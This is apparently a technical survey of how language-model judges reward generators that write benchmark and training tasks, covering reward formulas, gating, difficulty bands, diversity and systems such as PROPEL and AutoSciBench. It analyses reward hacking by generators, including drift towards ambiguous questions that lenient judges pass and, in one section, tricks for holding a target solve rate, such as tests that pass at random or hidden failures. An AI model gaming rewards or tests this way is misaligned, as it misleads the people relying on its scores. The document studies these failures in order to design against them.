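# Language Model Judges as the Reward for Generating Hard Evaluation Tasks

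## What it means to let a judge reward a task generator

A benchmark is a collection of tasks that developers give to many AI models under the same conditions to compare them. Each task includes a question or assignment, any files or software environment it needs, and a way of scoring answers. People have mostly written these tasks by hand, but some systems now use a language model to write them. One model proposes a task, other models attempt it, and a further model acts as judge. The judge's verdict determines which proposals earn a reward, go back for revision or stay in the collection.

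Task generation is under pressure to be automated because models master new benchmarks so quickly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks being introduced and then beaten "with clockwork regularity". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public programming tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

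Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level yet observed. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get $R$, then compute an index, $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. In calculating the standard error, they replace the number of tasks with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, if a benchmark has 400 tasks, a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88%, they use 20 as the number of tasks. The standard error is then about 10 percentage points, and the index is 0.96.

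By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were highly saturated, with a value of 0.7 or more. That count depends on the formula using the square root of the number of tasks. If the formula used all 400 tasks instead, the invented benchmark above would score 0.44, and only 18.3% of the real benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band when the researchers made that change. The ordering of benchmarks from least to most saturated was much more stable. Age and a small number of test items were most consistently associated with saturation. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can also be good news, since it can mean that leading models have solved the problem a valid test measures.

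Replacing a saturated benchmark by hand is expensive, especially in the sciences, where *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the time, labour and expertise required. Fixed tests can also become contaminated when their items leak into models' training data. Generating tests automatically could address both problems, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluations that generate single-use test cases. It is less clear whether machine-written benchmarks last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation among fully synthetic benchmarks, but those are also young, and expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of comparable age. The case for automation therefore rests on cost and speed.

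### One round of the loop

The generator is the model that writes or revises tasks. Papers also call it the proposer, challenger, questioner or designer. A solver is a model that attempts the tasks, and its failures show how hard they are. The judge is a language model that scores answers, tasks or records of attempts. Each task has an answer key, which is the reference answer used to score attempts. A verifier is a program that does some of the same work as a judge but applies a fixed rule, such as exact match or running a set of tests.

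In an invented example, the generator is told to write a short question about time zones. It writes: "A ferry leaves Tarn at 23:40 on Friday. The crossing to Voss takes 50 minutes, and clocks in Voss run one hour behind those in Tarn. On what day does the crossing end?" The answer key is "Friday", because the ferry arrives at 00:30 on Saturday Tarn time, which is 23:30 on Friday in Voss.

A solver makes eight attempts at a question. Two arrive at Friday and six at Saturday. The judge compares each attempt with the answer key, which says Friday, and accepts "still Friday, about half past eleven", which an exact-match verifier would reject. The solve rate, the share of attempts scored correct, is 2/8, or 0.25. The judge also decides whether the question is clear. This example uses a crude reward, equal to one minus the solve rate if the judge passes the question and zero if it does not.

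The draft doesn't specify whose clocks count, and the six Saturday answers are right by Tarn's clocks. A task is broken if it is ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly scored, and sound otherwise, so this one is broken. The draft earns nothing if the judge catches the ambiguity, but if the judge misses it, the draft earns 0.75, the same as a sound, hard question with the same solve rate.

Adding "by the clocks in Voss" repairs the question. Suppose five of eight attempts now give Friday. The solve rate rises to 0.625 and the reward drops to 0.375, so if the judge misses the flaw in the original question, the repair halves the generator's reward. A generator that trains on this signal for long enough will drift towards vague wording. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure.

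How far the drift can go depends largely on the judge's errors. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers, or of broken tasks, that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers, or of sound tasks, that it fails. The builders can't calculate either rate from the loop's scores, because those scores are based on the judge's verdicts. To estimate the rates, they need a hidden check, a measure of correctness that they use only for auditing and that neither the judge nor any trained model has access to. For questions like the ferry one, a person could work through a random sample by hand.

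### How the verdict reaches the generator

A judge-rewarded loop is a series of such rounds in which the judge's output determines what the generator trains towards, revises or keeps. The judge's output can affect the generator in quite different ways.

The judge's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a question writer this way and also uses the judge's score as a filter, dropping questions below a threshold. Filtering alone doesn't change the generator's weights. If one draft in fifty is vague, a lenient judge will let too many vague drafts through, but the generator will keep writing them at the same rate. When the score is used as the reward, each vague draft that scores well makes the generator more likely to write another.

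The judge can also write criticism for the generator to use when revising a task. Kim and colleagues steer their scientific tasks with this kind of feedback. A comment such as "Say whose clocks you mean" gives the generator far more information than a score of zero. But the criticism is only as good as the judge's diagnosis, and a judge instructed to make tasks harder may well suggest complications that break them.

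Where weights do change, the usual method works from group-relative scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model produces $G$ outputs for one prompt, output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the training rule turns the reward into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which raises the probability of outputs with a positive value and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. The group's own average serves as the baseline, so nobody has to train a second large model to predict rewards. Take a solver with two right answers out of eight, scored 1 or 0: the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation 0.43, and each right answer gets +1.73 while each wrong one gets −0.58. For rewards of this right-or-wrong kind, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations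 on One Number*, prove that the update scales with the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ right answers. An even split therefore teaches most, and a unanimous group teaches nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as making nearly unanimous groups louder, and some variants of the method leave the division out.

For a generator, the group is a set of drafts from the same prompt. If one vague draft gets a reward of 0.75 and three sound ones get 0.375 each, the vague draft's advantage is +1.73. The advantage would be the same if its reward were 0.38, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A small but steady leniency in the judge can therefore have as much effect as a large one, at least within a group.

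### Why use a judge at all

Where a verifier exists, it is usually the safer source of reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run that used fixed rules to reward mathematics, code and logic, such as checking a final answer in a required format or running code against test cases. The company kept neural reward models away from those subjects after observing that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It had no such rules for general requests, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked the same problem. Those models were networks trained to output a score, not language models grading on instruction, and they scored answers rather than tasks. A generator would probably find similar weaknesses in a judge, but this is an inference from the DeepSeek results.

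Builders accept the risk because some answers, such as explanations and research plans, can be correctly worded in many ways. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study in which several models wrote benchmarks, used exact, numeric or symbolic matching wherever possible and a judge only for the rest. About 22% of roughly 152,000 responses still needed the judge.

The other reason for using a judge is that no simple program can determine whether a question is clear, fair, or worth asking. An exact-match verifier runs on the vague ferry question and marks six defensible answers wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a separate judge to look for ambiguity and wrong answer keys. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) instead generates a scoring program with every new task, to avoid the instability of judges. This makes scoring repeatable, but a program with the wrong rule will repeat the same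 error, so the task still needs checking.

### AutoBencher: benchmark writing as optimisation

The idea of treating a benchmark as something to optimise predates most of these loops. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, work that first circulated in 2024, wrote down what they wanted from a set of questions as formulas and had GPT-4 search for topics that scored well. For a topic $c$, let $v_c$ be the list of accuracies that existing models reach on its questions. Then:

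- Difficulty is $1 - \max v_c$, the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the mean absolute deviation of $v_c$, or how far apart the models lie.
- Novelty is one minus a rank correlation. A regression predicts $v_c$ from the models' accuracies on older benchmarks, and novelty is high where the predicted ranking and the real one disagree.

The search maximises novelty plus weighted difficulty and separability. It treats salience, the requirement that a topic matter, as a constraint. For knowledge questions, the topic's Wikipedia article had to have at least 500,000 views.

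Each run had eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions for each, and a candidate model answered them. The candidate's accuracy on each topic went into the prompt for the next round. The winner was chosen at the end using the full formula. GPT-4 could consult Wikipedia or run Python while writing, but the candidate could not use either. These tools let GPT-4 write questions it could not have answered unaided and gave the answer keys some grounding. A run cost about $15.

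On history questions, the best model's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 10.3% on human-written sets. The search also found unexpected results, such as Gemini Pro falling from an average rank of 6 in economics to 16 on questions about Fordism. But in the reported scores, separability fell in mathematics, and difficulty fell sharply for multilingual questions.

The formula has no term for correctness. A wrong answer key raises measured difficulty just as a hard question does, so the search mildly favors topics where GPT-4 writes bad keys. Li and colleagues had crowd workers check the keys afterwards and found errors in about 5% of questions overall and 6.7% of history questions. Wrong keys could therefore account for perhaps seven of the 44 points of difficulty in history, so most of the gain would remain. Some questions were also unclear. One printed sample asks what a carbon isotope ratio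 is "below normal", and its key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". Later systems added judges partly to catch questions like that.

### Tasks that train and tasks that measure

A 5% error rate has different consequences in a training set than in a benchmark. If a training task is unsolvable, all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the solver learns nothing. This wastes computing time, but training already wastes a good deal of it. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, the attempts in 44% of groups of eight would all succeed or all fail. A wrong answer key does more harm if some attempts match it, because training then rewards the error. Even then, the developer can test the finished model on other tasks to see whether it improved.

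A measuring task has no such later test, because people act on its score directly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers move from that benchmark to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the advice in July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. An automated pipeline with human oversight had flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers had flagged 34.1%. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so loose that incomplete work passed.

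The best pass rate, 80.3%, is surprisingly high given those figures. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would reach only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests would explain some of those passes, and the model may also have matched or remembered details that the instructions left out. Either way, the score misstates what the model can do, and OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety and deployment. Programs drew these tasks from the history of real software projects, so no generator wrote them, but the audit still shows how broken tasks distort a measurement, whatever their source.

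Unlike a training set, a benchmark also has to rank models that its builders never used. Its tasks therefore need good discrimination, which is how well success on one task tracks success on the rest of the benchmark across many models. The tasks also need to be tested on held-out models, which played no part in generating or selecting them, since questions chosen because one solver failed them may be hard only for that solver. A loop that trains solvers can succeed without meeting either requirement, and with a fair share of broken tasks, as long as its solver improves. In a benchmark, the same share of broken tasks would affect every reported score.

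## Writing the reward for the task generator

The reward in the ferry example was one minus the solve rate, which gave the ambiguous question twice the reward of the repaired one. Designing a better reward means deciding what the judge scores, how to combine those scores with difficulty, how hard the tasks should be, and how to stop the generator from writing the same task repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from systems that generate tasks to train a solver and then measure the solver's accuracy on other tests. Those results provide little direct evidence of whether the tasks would make a good benchmark.

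### What the judge scores

A judge can score the solver's answers, the task, or both. When it scores answers, wrongly rejecting correct ones makes the task look harder than it is. Suppose a solver answers six of eight attempts correctly and the judge wrongly rejects two of the six. The measured solve rate drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the failure rate doubles. A generator that is rewarded more for harder tasks will then drift towards questions whose correct answers the judge fails to recognise.

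An answer key makes the judge's work easier. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) trains one model both to write and to answer questions that require a search engine. The generator starts from a known answer and writes a question that leads to it, so the judge only has to decide whether the solver's answer means the same thing as the known one.

Two other systems check answers with a fixed rule and use the judge only to score the task, so the judge's errors can't distort the solve rate. *CasePlay* (2026) generates multiple-choice questions from published medical case reports. Its judge scores whether a question requires several clinical clues, how deep the reasoning goes, and whether the wrong options are plausible. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) generates theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its judge scores how cleanly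 each theorem is stated and how closely it relates to a harder target problem.

Some loops have no answer key and no judge to grade answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats the solver's most common answer as correct for arithmetic and algebra, and *D²Evo* (2026) does the same for reasoning questions. The "solve rate" then measures how often the solver's answers agree with each other. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, the question looks easy and the mistake becomes the key. A benchmark that used this key would mark correct answers as wrong.

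### Adding the scores together

Multi-Agent Evolve, the system Chen and colleagues built, has no answer key and uses a judge for both answers and questions. Its generator's reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}Q + \tfrac{1}{3}D + \tfrac{1}{3}F, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(a_i).$$

$Q$ is the judge's score for the question, and $V(a_i)$ is its score for the solver's $i$-th answer, so the difficulty $D$ is high when the judge gives the answers low scores. $F$ is 1 if the generator puts its question in exactly one pair of tags, 0.5 if it produces several pairs, and 0 otherwise. The judge uses a ten-point scale, on which unsolvable or contradictory questions should get 1 to 3, ambiguous ones 4 to 7, and clear, sound ones 8 to 10. Only questions with a quality of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, enter the solver's training pool.

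One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plays all three roles and trains on all of them at once. As the judge, it earns a reward only for putting its score in the right format, not for judging accurately.

The starting model averaged 55.33 across 22 benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. Training from 16 questions the model had written itself raised the average to 58.51. The best version began with 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers, showed the generator an example from the pool about half the time, and averaged 59.87. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 967 questions with their answers lowered the average to 53.87.

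Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the best version:

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.87 |
| No format reward | 59.44 |
| No training in the generator role | 57.90 |
| No training in the solver role | 57.79 |
| No training in the judge role | 57.24 |
| No quality filter | 56.15 |

Removing the filter lowered scores the most, almost entirely on unfamiliar material. The average on the eight benchmarks unlike the starting questions fell from 43.96 to 33.14, while the average on the other fourteen fell by only about one point. These figures come without any spread across training runs, so the gaps of one or two points are weak evidence. The ablations support filtering the pool, but none of them removed $Q$ from the reward, so they don't show that adding a quality score stops a generator from exploiting the reward.

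The reward may favor a broken task over a sound one even when the judge scores quality correctly. A hypothetical broken task that defeats every attempt, with quality 0.2, difficulty 1 and format 1, receives 0.73. A sound but easy task, with quality 0.9 and difficulty 0.2, receives 0.70. If the judge mistakenly gives the broken task a quality of 0.6, its reward rises to 0.87, which is also higher than the 0.80 for a sound task of difficulty 0.5. For a question that is only ambiguous, 0.6 would be a correct quality score, since it falls in the range that the rubric prescribes.

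The 0.7 filter keeps the broken task out of the pool under either reading. But the generator still earns reward for drafts the filter rejects, so it learns to write more of them.

The format score offers little protection. Once nearly every draft has the right tags, it adds the same third of a point to all of them and cancels out when training compares drafts. A 0.1 gain in difficulty then fully offsets a 0.1 loss in quality.

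### Making validity a gate

A gate prevents that trade. The judge, or preferably a program, first decides whether a task is valid. An invalid task gets a fixed penalty however hard it looks, and only valid tasks are rewarded for difficulty. The table below applies several rules to the same invented tasks. The gate gives −0.2 to any task with a judged quality below 0.7 and gives every other task a reward equal to its difficulty. The last column also gives zero reward to a task that no attempt solves.

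| Task | Judged quality | Difficulty | Sum | Product | Gate | Gate, zero if unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, read correctly | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Broken, misread | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Broken, badly misread | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sound, easy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sound, medium | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

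With the gate, misreading 0.2 as 0.6 no longer matters, but misreading it as 0.8 matters more than before because the broken task then gets the largest reward in the table. The judge's false acceptance rate is therefore the number to monitor. If the judge passes a certain kind of unsolvable task with probability $f$, that kind gets an average reward of $f - 0.2(1-f)$. A sound task of medium difficulty that the judge wrongly rejects one time in ten averages 0.43, so the unsolvable kind has the higher average reward once $f$ exceeds about 0.53. Few judges are that bad overall, but the generator can exploit the judge by producing a single kind of broken task that it usually passes.

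Multiplying quality by difficulty is gentler than a gate but isn't enough on its own. In the table, the misread broken task still scores higher than both sound ones. Bailey and colleagues use a product, but they also give zero to any theorem that the solver never proves and to the easiest 30% of each batch. The zero for unproved theorems is the main protection against impossible tasks, since Lean guarantees that a proved theorem is provable. Their judge addresses a different problem. Without it, the generator drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and more than 80% of its theorems ended in a chain of "or" clauses. With the judge, the share stayed close to that of the original problem set. The researchers wrote the judge's instructions after reading the problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws, so the judge was looking for failures they had already seen.

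Lu and colleagues found that training for validity and difficulty together was inefficient and left the difficulty objective open to reward hacking. They switched to a hard filter that keeps a question only if the solver answers it correctly using the documents the generator found while writing it. For each remaining question, the generator's reward is one minus the solver's solve rate when it searches for itself. Unlike in Multi-Agent Evolve, rejected questions don't contribute to the generator's training. Without the filter, the solver averaged 49.5 on general questions and 36.7 on questions that require several steps. The best version of the filter raised those scores to 60.0 and 41.6.

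This check still has a loophole. After reading five biographies, the generator can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer with those five documents but impossible without them. Mixing four unrelated documents into the check makes it harder for such questions to pass, and this version produced the best scores. With seven unrelated documents, scores fell below those with none, which Lu and colleagues attribute to confusion during the check.

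A formula can include a gate and still undervalue soundness among the tasks that pass. *CoDiQ* (2026) trains a model to make questions progressively harder. Its reward is zero if a question is unsolvable, repetitive or easier than the previous version. Otherwise it depends on the confidence $c$ that the question is solvable, with a floor of 0.5, and the increase in difficulty $\Delta$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6\,c & \text{if } \Delta = 0,\\ 0.2\,c + 0.8\,(0.8 + 0.2\,\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta > 0. \end{cases}$$

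Among questions that pass the gate, any increase in difficulty outweighs any doubt about solvability. A question that is barely harder than before earns at least 0.74, even when $c$ is at its floor, which is more than the 0.6 that a question no harder than before can earn when $c$ is 1.

The size of the penalty also matters under group-relative training, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has one invalid draft and three valid ones with rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the penalty is −1, the valid drafts have advantages of 0.26, 0.56 and 0.87. If it is −0.1, they have advantages of −0.17, 0.51 and 1.18. The larger penalty leaves less than half as much difference between the easiest and hardest valid tasks, so the generator mostly learns to write valid tasks. A large penalty may suit early training, when many drafts fail, better than later training.

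*CasePlay* avoids some of these scaling problems by normalising each score separately within the group before adding them, with a weight of 0.2 on each of the three judge scores. No score can then dominate just because it has a wider range. However, as is usual with group-relative scores, a trivial preference of the judge can count as much as a real difference in quality.

### How hard to aim

A reward based only on failure is highest for tasks that no attempt solves, and broken tasks accumulate among them. Most recent systems instead reward tasks with intermediate solve rates. The table shows the reward for a valid task under several rules, by the number of solves in eight attempts.

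*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called PROPEL to train generators for mathematics, code puzzles and software bugs.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
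| Lu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Wolf and colleagues, target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *CasePlay*, difficulty only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

*Ask-E* (2026), an environment for training and testing question writers, uses two fixed solvers. A question scores 1.0 if exactly one of them answers correctly, 0.2 if both do, and −0.2 if neither does. Scoring too-easy questions above too-hard ones helped, possibly because unclear questions tend to end up in the "too hard" group. The reward favors questions that separate two models, which is close to what a benchmark needs, although *Ask-E* uses it to train the question writer.

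Rewarding a middle range of solve rates excludes only the broken tasks that defeat every attempt. The ambiguous ferry question had two solves in eight attempts, inside PROPEL's band of one to three. Its repaired version had five and would get no reward. The problem is worse with multiple choice. On a four-option question with a randomly chosen key, a solver that guesses will match the key in one to three of eight attempts about 79% of the time. The band therefore needs a separate check on the task that doesn't rely on the solve rate.

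Questions at the ideal difficulty can still vary widely in quality. *CasePlay* examined questions that its solver answered correctly exactly half the time, all written by an earlier system that rewarded difficulty alone. A model applying the rubric gave 31.3% of them a score of 0.6 or less. Training on a random selection of these questions raised a solver's average from 63.1 to 63.5, while training on those with higher rubric scores raised it to 64.3. The gain is small, but the questions all had the same solve rate, so the judge's scores provided information that the solve rate did not.

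With only a few attempts, the generator's best target also differs from the peak of the formula. Wei and colleagues pay $1-1.8s$ for a solve rate $s$ strictly between 0 and 1, which seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never manages. But a task with a true solve rate of 5% comes out at zero in eight attempts about two times in three, and then it earns −0.8. If the true rate is $p$ and the solver makes $G$ attempts, the expected reward is

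$$1 - 1.8\left[p + (1-p)^G\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^* = 1 - G^{-1/(G-1)}$, which is 0.26 for eight attempts and 0.06 for 64. Wei and colleagues put the best target for eight attempts at around 0.2. Changing the size of the penalty does not change $p^*$, so getting harder tasks from this kind of reward requires more attempts.

A solve-rate reward may not be worth using in training. When Wei and colleagues replaced theirs with +1 for valid bugs and −1 for invalid ones, the solver ended up almost as good. They suspect that the generator can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. But this result is about the solver, which can learn from tasks of many difficulties. A benchmark needs tasks of suitable difficulty, and the result doesn't show that a generator will produce them without a solve-rate reward.

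The right range of solve rates may also differ between training and benchmarking. Training needs some successes to learn from, but a benchmark can include sound tasks that no current model solves, because they leave room for future models to improve. A strict rule against tasks with zero solves would discard these. A builder could instead set unsolved tasks aside for experts to check, without rewarding the generator for them. This would keep the useful ones without teaching the generator to aim for tasks that no model solves.

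### PROPEL: predicting difficulty

Running a solver eight times on every draft is slow, particularly for software tasks, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues replace those runs with a prediction. A generator first writes a large collection of tasks, and a solver attempts each one. Tasks solved in one to three of eight attempts get a positive label. For software bugs, the solver makes only three attempts, and one or two solves count as positive.

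The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes a task. The probe predicts whether the task will land in the target band. During reinforcement learning, each draft is first checked for validity. For example, a code puzzle must execute, and a planted bug must make at least one previously passing test fail. Invalid drafts get a fixed penalty (−0.2 for software), and valid ones get the probe's score.

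PROPEL's reward is not a judge. No language model reads the task and gives a verdict on it, and the probe predicts only difficulty. PROPEL bears on judge-rewarded loops because it shows what a gate, a difficulty band and a fixed learned scorer do to the tasks themselves. Wolf and colleagues measured this by running real solvers on fresh tasks after training:

| Domain and solver | Tasks in the band before | After |
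|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles, 3B solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles, 7B solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3B solver | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, 7B solver | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software bugs, familiar projects | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Software bugs, new projects | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The mathematics figures cover only tasks with a trusted answer key. Two reference models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Phi-4, each answered every task twice, and a task was included only if all four answers agreed. This is an easy way to filter out wrong keys, but two models can share a mistake. It also removes tasks that the reference models can't solve consistently, so a benchmark built with this rule would be limited to problems those two models can solve.

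The probes were surprisingly weak for such gains, with balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. On code puzzles with the 3B solver, Wolf and colleagues also trained a generator directly on live solver results. That generator reached 14.0% using 53,664 solver attempts, while PROPEL reached 20.0% using 22,592. They also compared ways of combining validity with the probe's score, and a hard gate gave the best overall balance of useful tasks and variety.

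The software results are less clear. They come from a single training run, and the figure for new projects rests on 6 of 61 bugs before training and 29 of 148 after it. During training, the share of bugs on new projects that no solver attempt fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%. Undoing the planted change repairs each bug, so a fix exists. But the trained generator made bugs that were too hard far more often than bugs of the target difficulty, and a benchmark builder would have to find out why they were so hard.

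### Keeping the tasks varied

PROPEL's generator also produced mostly one kind of puzzle. For the 3B solver, about 74% of its code puzzles were about sorting, up from 32% before training. Sorting puzzles scored well with the probe, and the reward did not fall when the generator repeated a topic. A benchmark built from these puzzles would mostly measure sorting.

Wolf and colleagues trained the generator with the lower of two probes' scores as the reward. The share of sorting tasks fell only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the band fell from 20.0% to 17.3%. For the 7B solver, the most common topic's share fell from 67% to 54%. They got a better result by collecting valid tasks that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful and training a second probe to reject them. In a single training run with the lower of these two scores as the reward, the most common topic made up 32% of tasks, and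 15.3% of tasks were in the band. When the second probe supplied the reward alone, the generator moved to easy text-manipulation puzzles, which made up 99.9% of its valid tasks.

A builder could try the same with two judges, though nobody has shown here that judges would behave like probes. The usual way to limit drift is to penalize the generator for moving away from the starting model. In PROPEL, a stronger penalty preserved variety but led to fewer tasks in the band, and with the weakest penalty, the mathematics generator collapsed completely.

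Rewarding variety directly requires a definition of what counts as different. *Ask-E* adds a bonus based on embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. Many other systems penalise questions that resemble others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that this penalty can shrink while repetition across rounds, and even within a round, keeps rising. It therefore compares each new question with a stored history and defines similarity by the reasoning skills that the solver uses. A question that only changes a train journey to a boat journey would then earn little credit for novelty.

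Another approach is to choose the topic before the generator starts writing. *CasePlay* extracts up to four separate points from each medical report and assigns them to drafts in turn. Its questions covered 42% of the source material, compared with 33% for the earlier system. Removing this step lowered the trained solver's average from 66.2 to 64.9. Because the assignment isn't part of the reward, the generator can't sacrifice it to earn more reward for difficulty.

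Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, divide a subject such as mathematics into a growing tree of topics and write questions from web pages about each one. If the solver's accuracy on a question is $p$, the reward is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls away from its peak at $p = 0.5$. Invalid questions get −0.1. The system returns more often to branches that have recently produced questions near that peak, while still exploring others. This worked better than random exploration for training a solver. In a benchmark it would over-represent whatever one solver currently half-knows, so fixed quotas for each topic are probably safer.

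Prompting for variety is a weak substitute for rewarding the generator. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, in groups of 16, and told it to cover a wide range of difficulty. These problems varied less than those from a generator that wrote one at a time and received a reward as it went.

### Holding the solve rate with one trick

Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough generator could exploit any reward based on a target solve rate. Such a reward is highest at some solve rate $p^*$. If the generator can write a task that the solver passes with probability $p^*$ whatever the solver does, the generator always earns the maximum reward and the solver learns nothing.

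The generator's simplest option is to write a test that passes at random with probability $p^*$. If the builder requires tests to be deterministic, the generator can use the submitted code to seed a pseudo-random number, so that each submission gets a fixed but arbitrary result. If the builder also requires the original, correct code to pass, the generator can write the test to always pass that code. If the generator can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest so thoroughly that the solver can't find the failure and does best by changing nothing.

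A generator with less freedom can still exploit a single setting without coming up with a new kind of problem. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the generator can add digits until the solve rate hits the target, and add more as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together and require all the answers to be correct. If the solver gets each part right 80% of the time, a chain of six parts has a solve rate of about 26%. When the solver improves to 90%, a chain of thirteen parts has a solve rate of about 25%.

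This argument concerns what the reward permits. The researchers doubt that a generator unaware of its situation would find the more elaborate tricks. Their own training run lasted 150 steps and improved the solver by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Still, PROPEL's sorting puzzles look like a mild version of the narrower strategy. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied real-world data and keeping the generator close to its original instructions.

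The same argument applies to benchmark tasks, even though a benchmark's solver needn't learn anything. A test that passes answers at random can produce exactly the target solve rate without distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Thousands of long multiplications may rank models consistently but measure only one narrow skill. Neither problem is visible in the solve rate. A builder can prevent random scoring by keeping the scoring program out of the generator's control, and can limit narrowness by capping how many tasks share a topic or a method of making them hard.

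## Revising tasks from a judge's feedback without training the generator

Most systems that build benchmarks put the judge's verdict, usually with reasons, into the prompt for the next draft instead of training the generator on a reward. The verdict then determines what the generator tries next and when it stops revising.

This design suits a benchmark of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. PROPEL needed 22,592 solver attempts to train one generator of code puzzles, while a loop that revises fifty tasks for up to ten rounds, with three attempts per round, needs at most 1,500. The difference matters when one attempt can take an hour of data analysis. Revision may also be the only option when a company offers the generator through an interface that doesn't allow training. But every new task has to go through the whole revision cycle, whereas a trained generator uses little compute per task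 once the training is done, so training is probably more efficient for tens of thousands of tasks.

### AutoSciBench step by step

Kim and colleagues released AutoSciBench, a system that writes data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, in October 2026. A single model plans, builds, attempts and judges each task. They ran the system once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol.

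Each task starts as a concept, which names a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations the solver must perform. In one example from crystal chemistry, the solver must compute two ratios from ionic radii and use them to classify a crystal structure. The model gets its first concepts from up to 100 questions in an existing benchmark for each field and from analysis workflows in recent papers.

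A recipe is a plan for building a task from the concept. It specifies where the data will come from, how the model will compute and check the answer, and what the question must not reveal. For the crystal task, the recipe puts the radii and the classification rules in two files and asks for the structure of one compound without giving any formulas. The model then follows the recipe to create the files, run code to get the answer key and write the question.

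A solver then attempts the task three times without access to the key, and an exact-match verifier scores each attempt. The judge reads the question, the files, the key and the full record of each attempt. It decides whether the task is verifiable, meaning that the question and files lead to one definite answer. It also rates the difficulty and gives its reasons. A verifiable task is easy if all the attempts succeed, moderate if only some do and hard if none do.

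The model revises any task that isn't both verifiable and hard. It usually changes the recipe, adding distractors or extra steps of inference if the task was too easy, or removing ambiguity if it wasn't verifiable. If four recipe revisions in a row fail, it changes the concept. The cycle runs for at most ten rounds. One version of each task enters the benchmark, preferably one with a higher difficulty rating, so some easy and moderate tasks can still get in.

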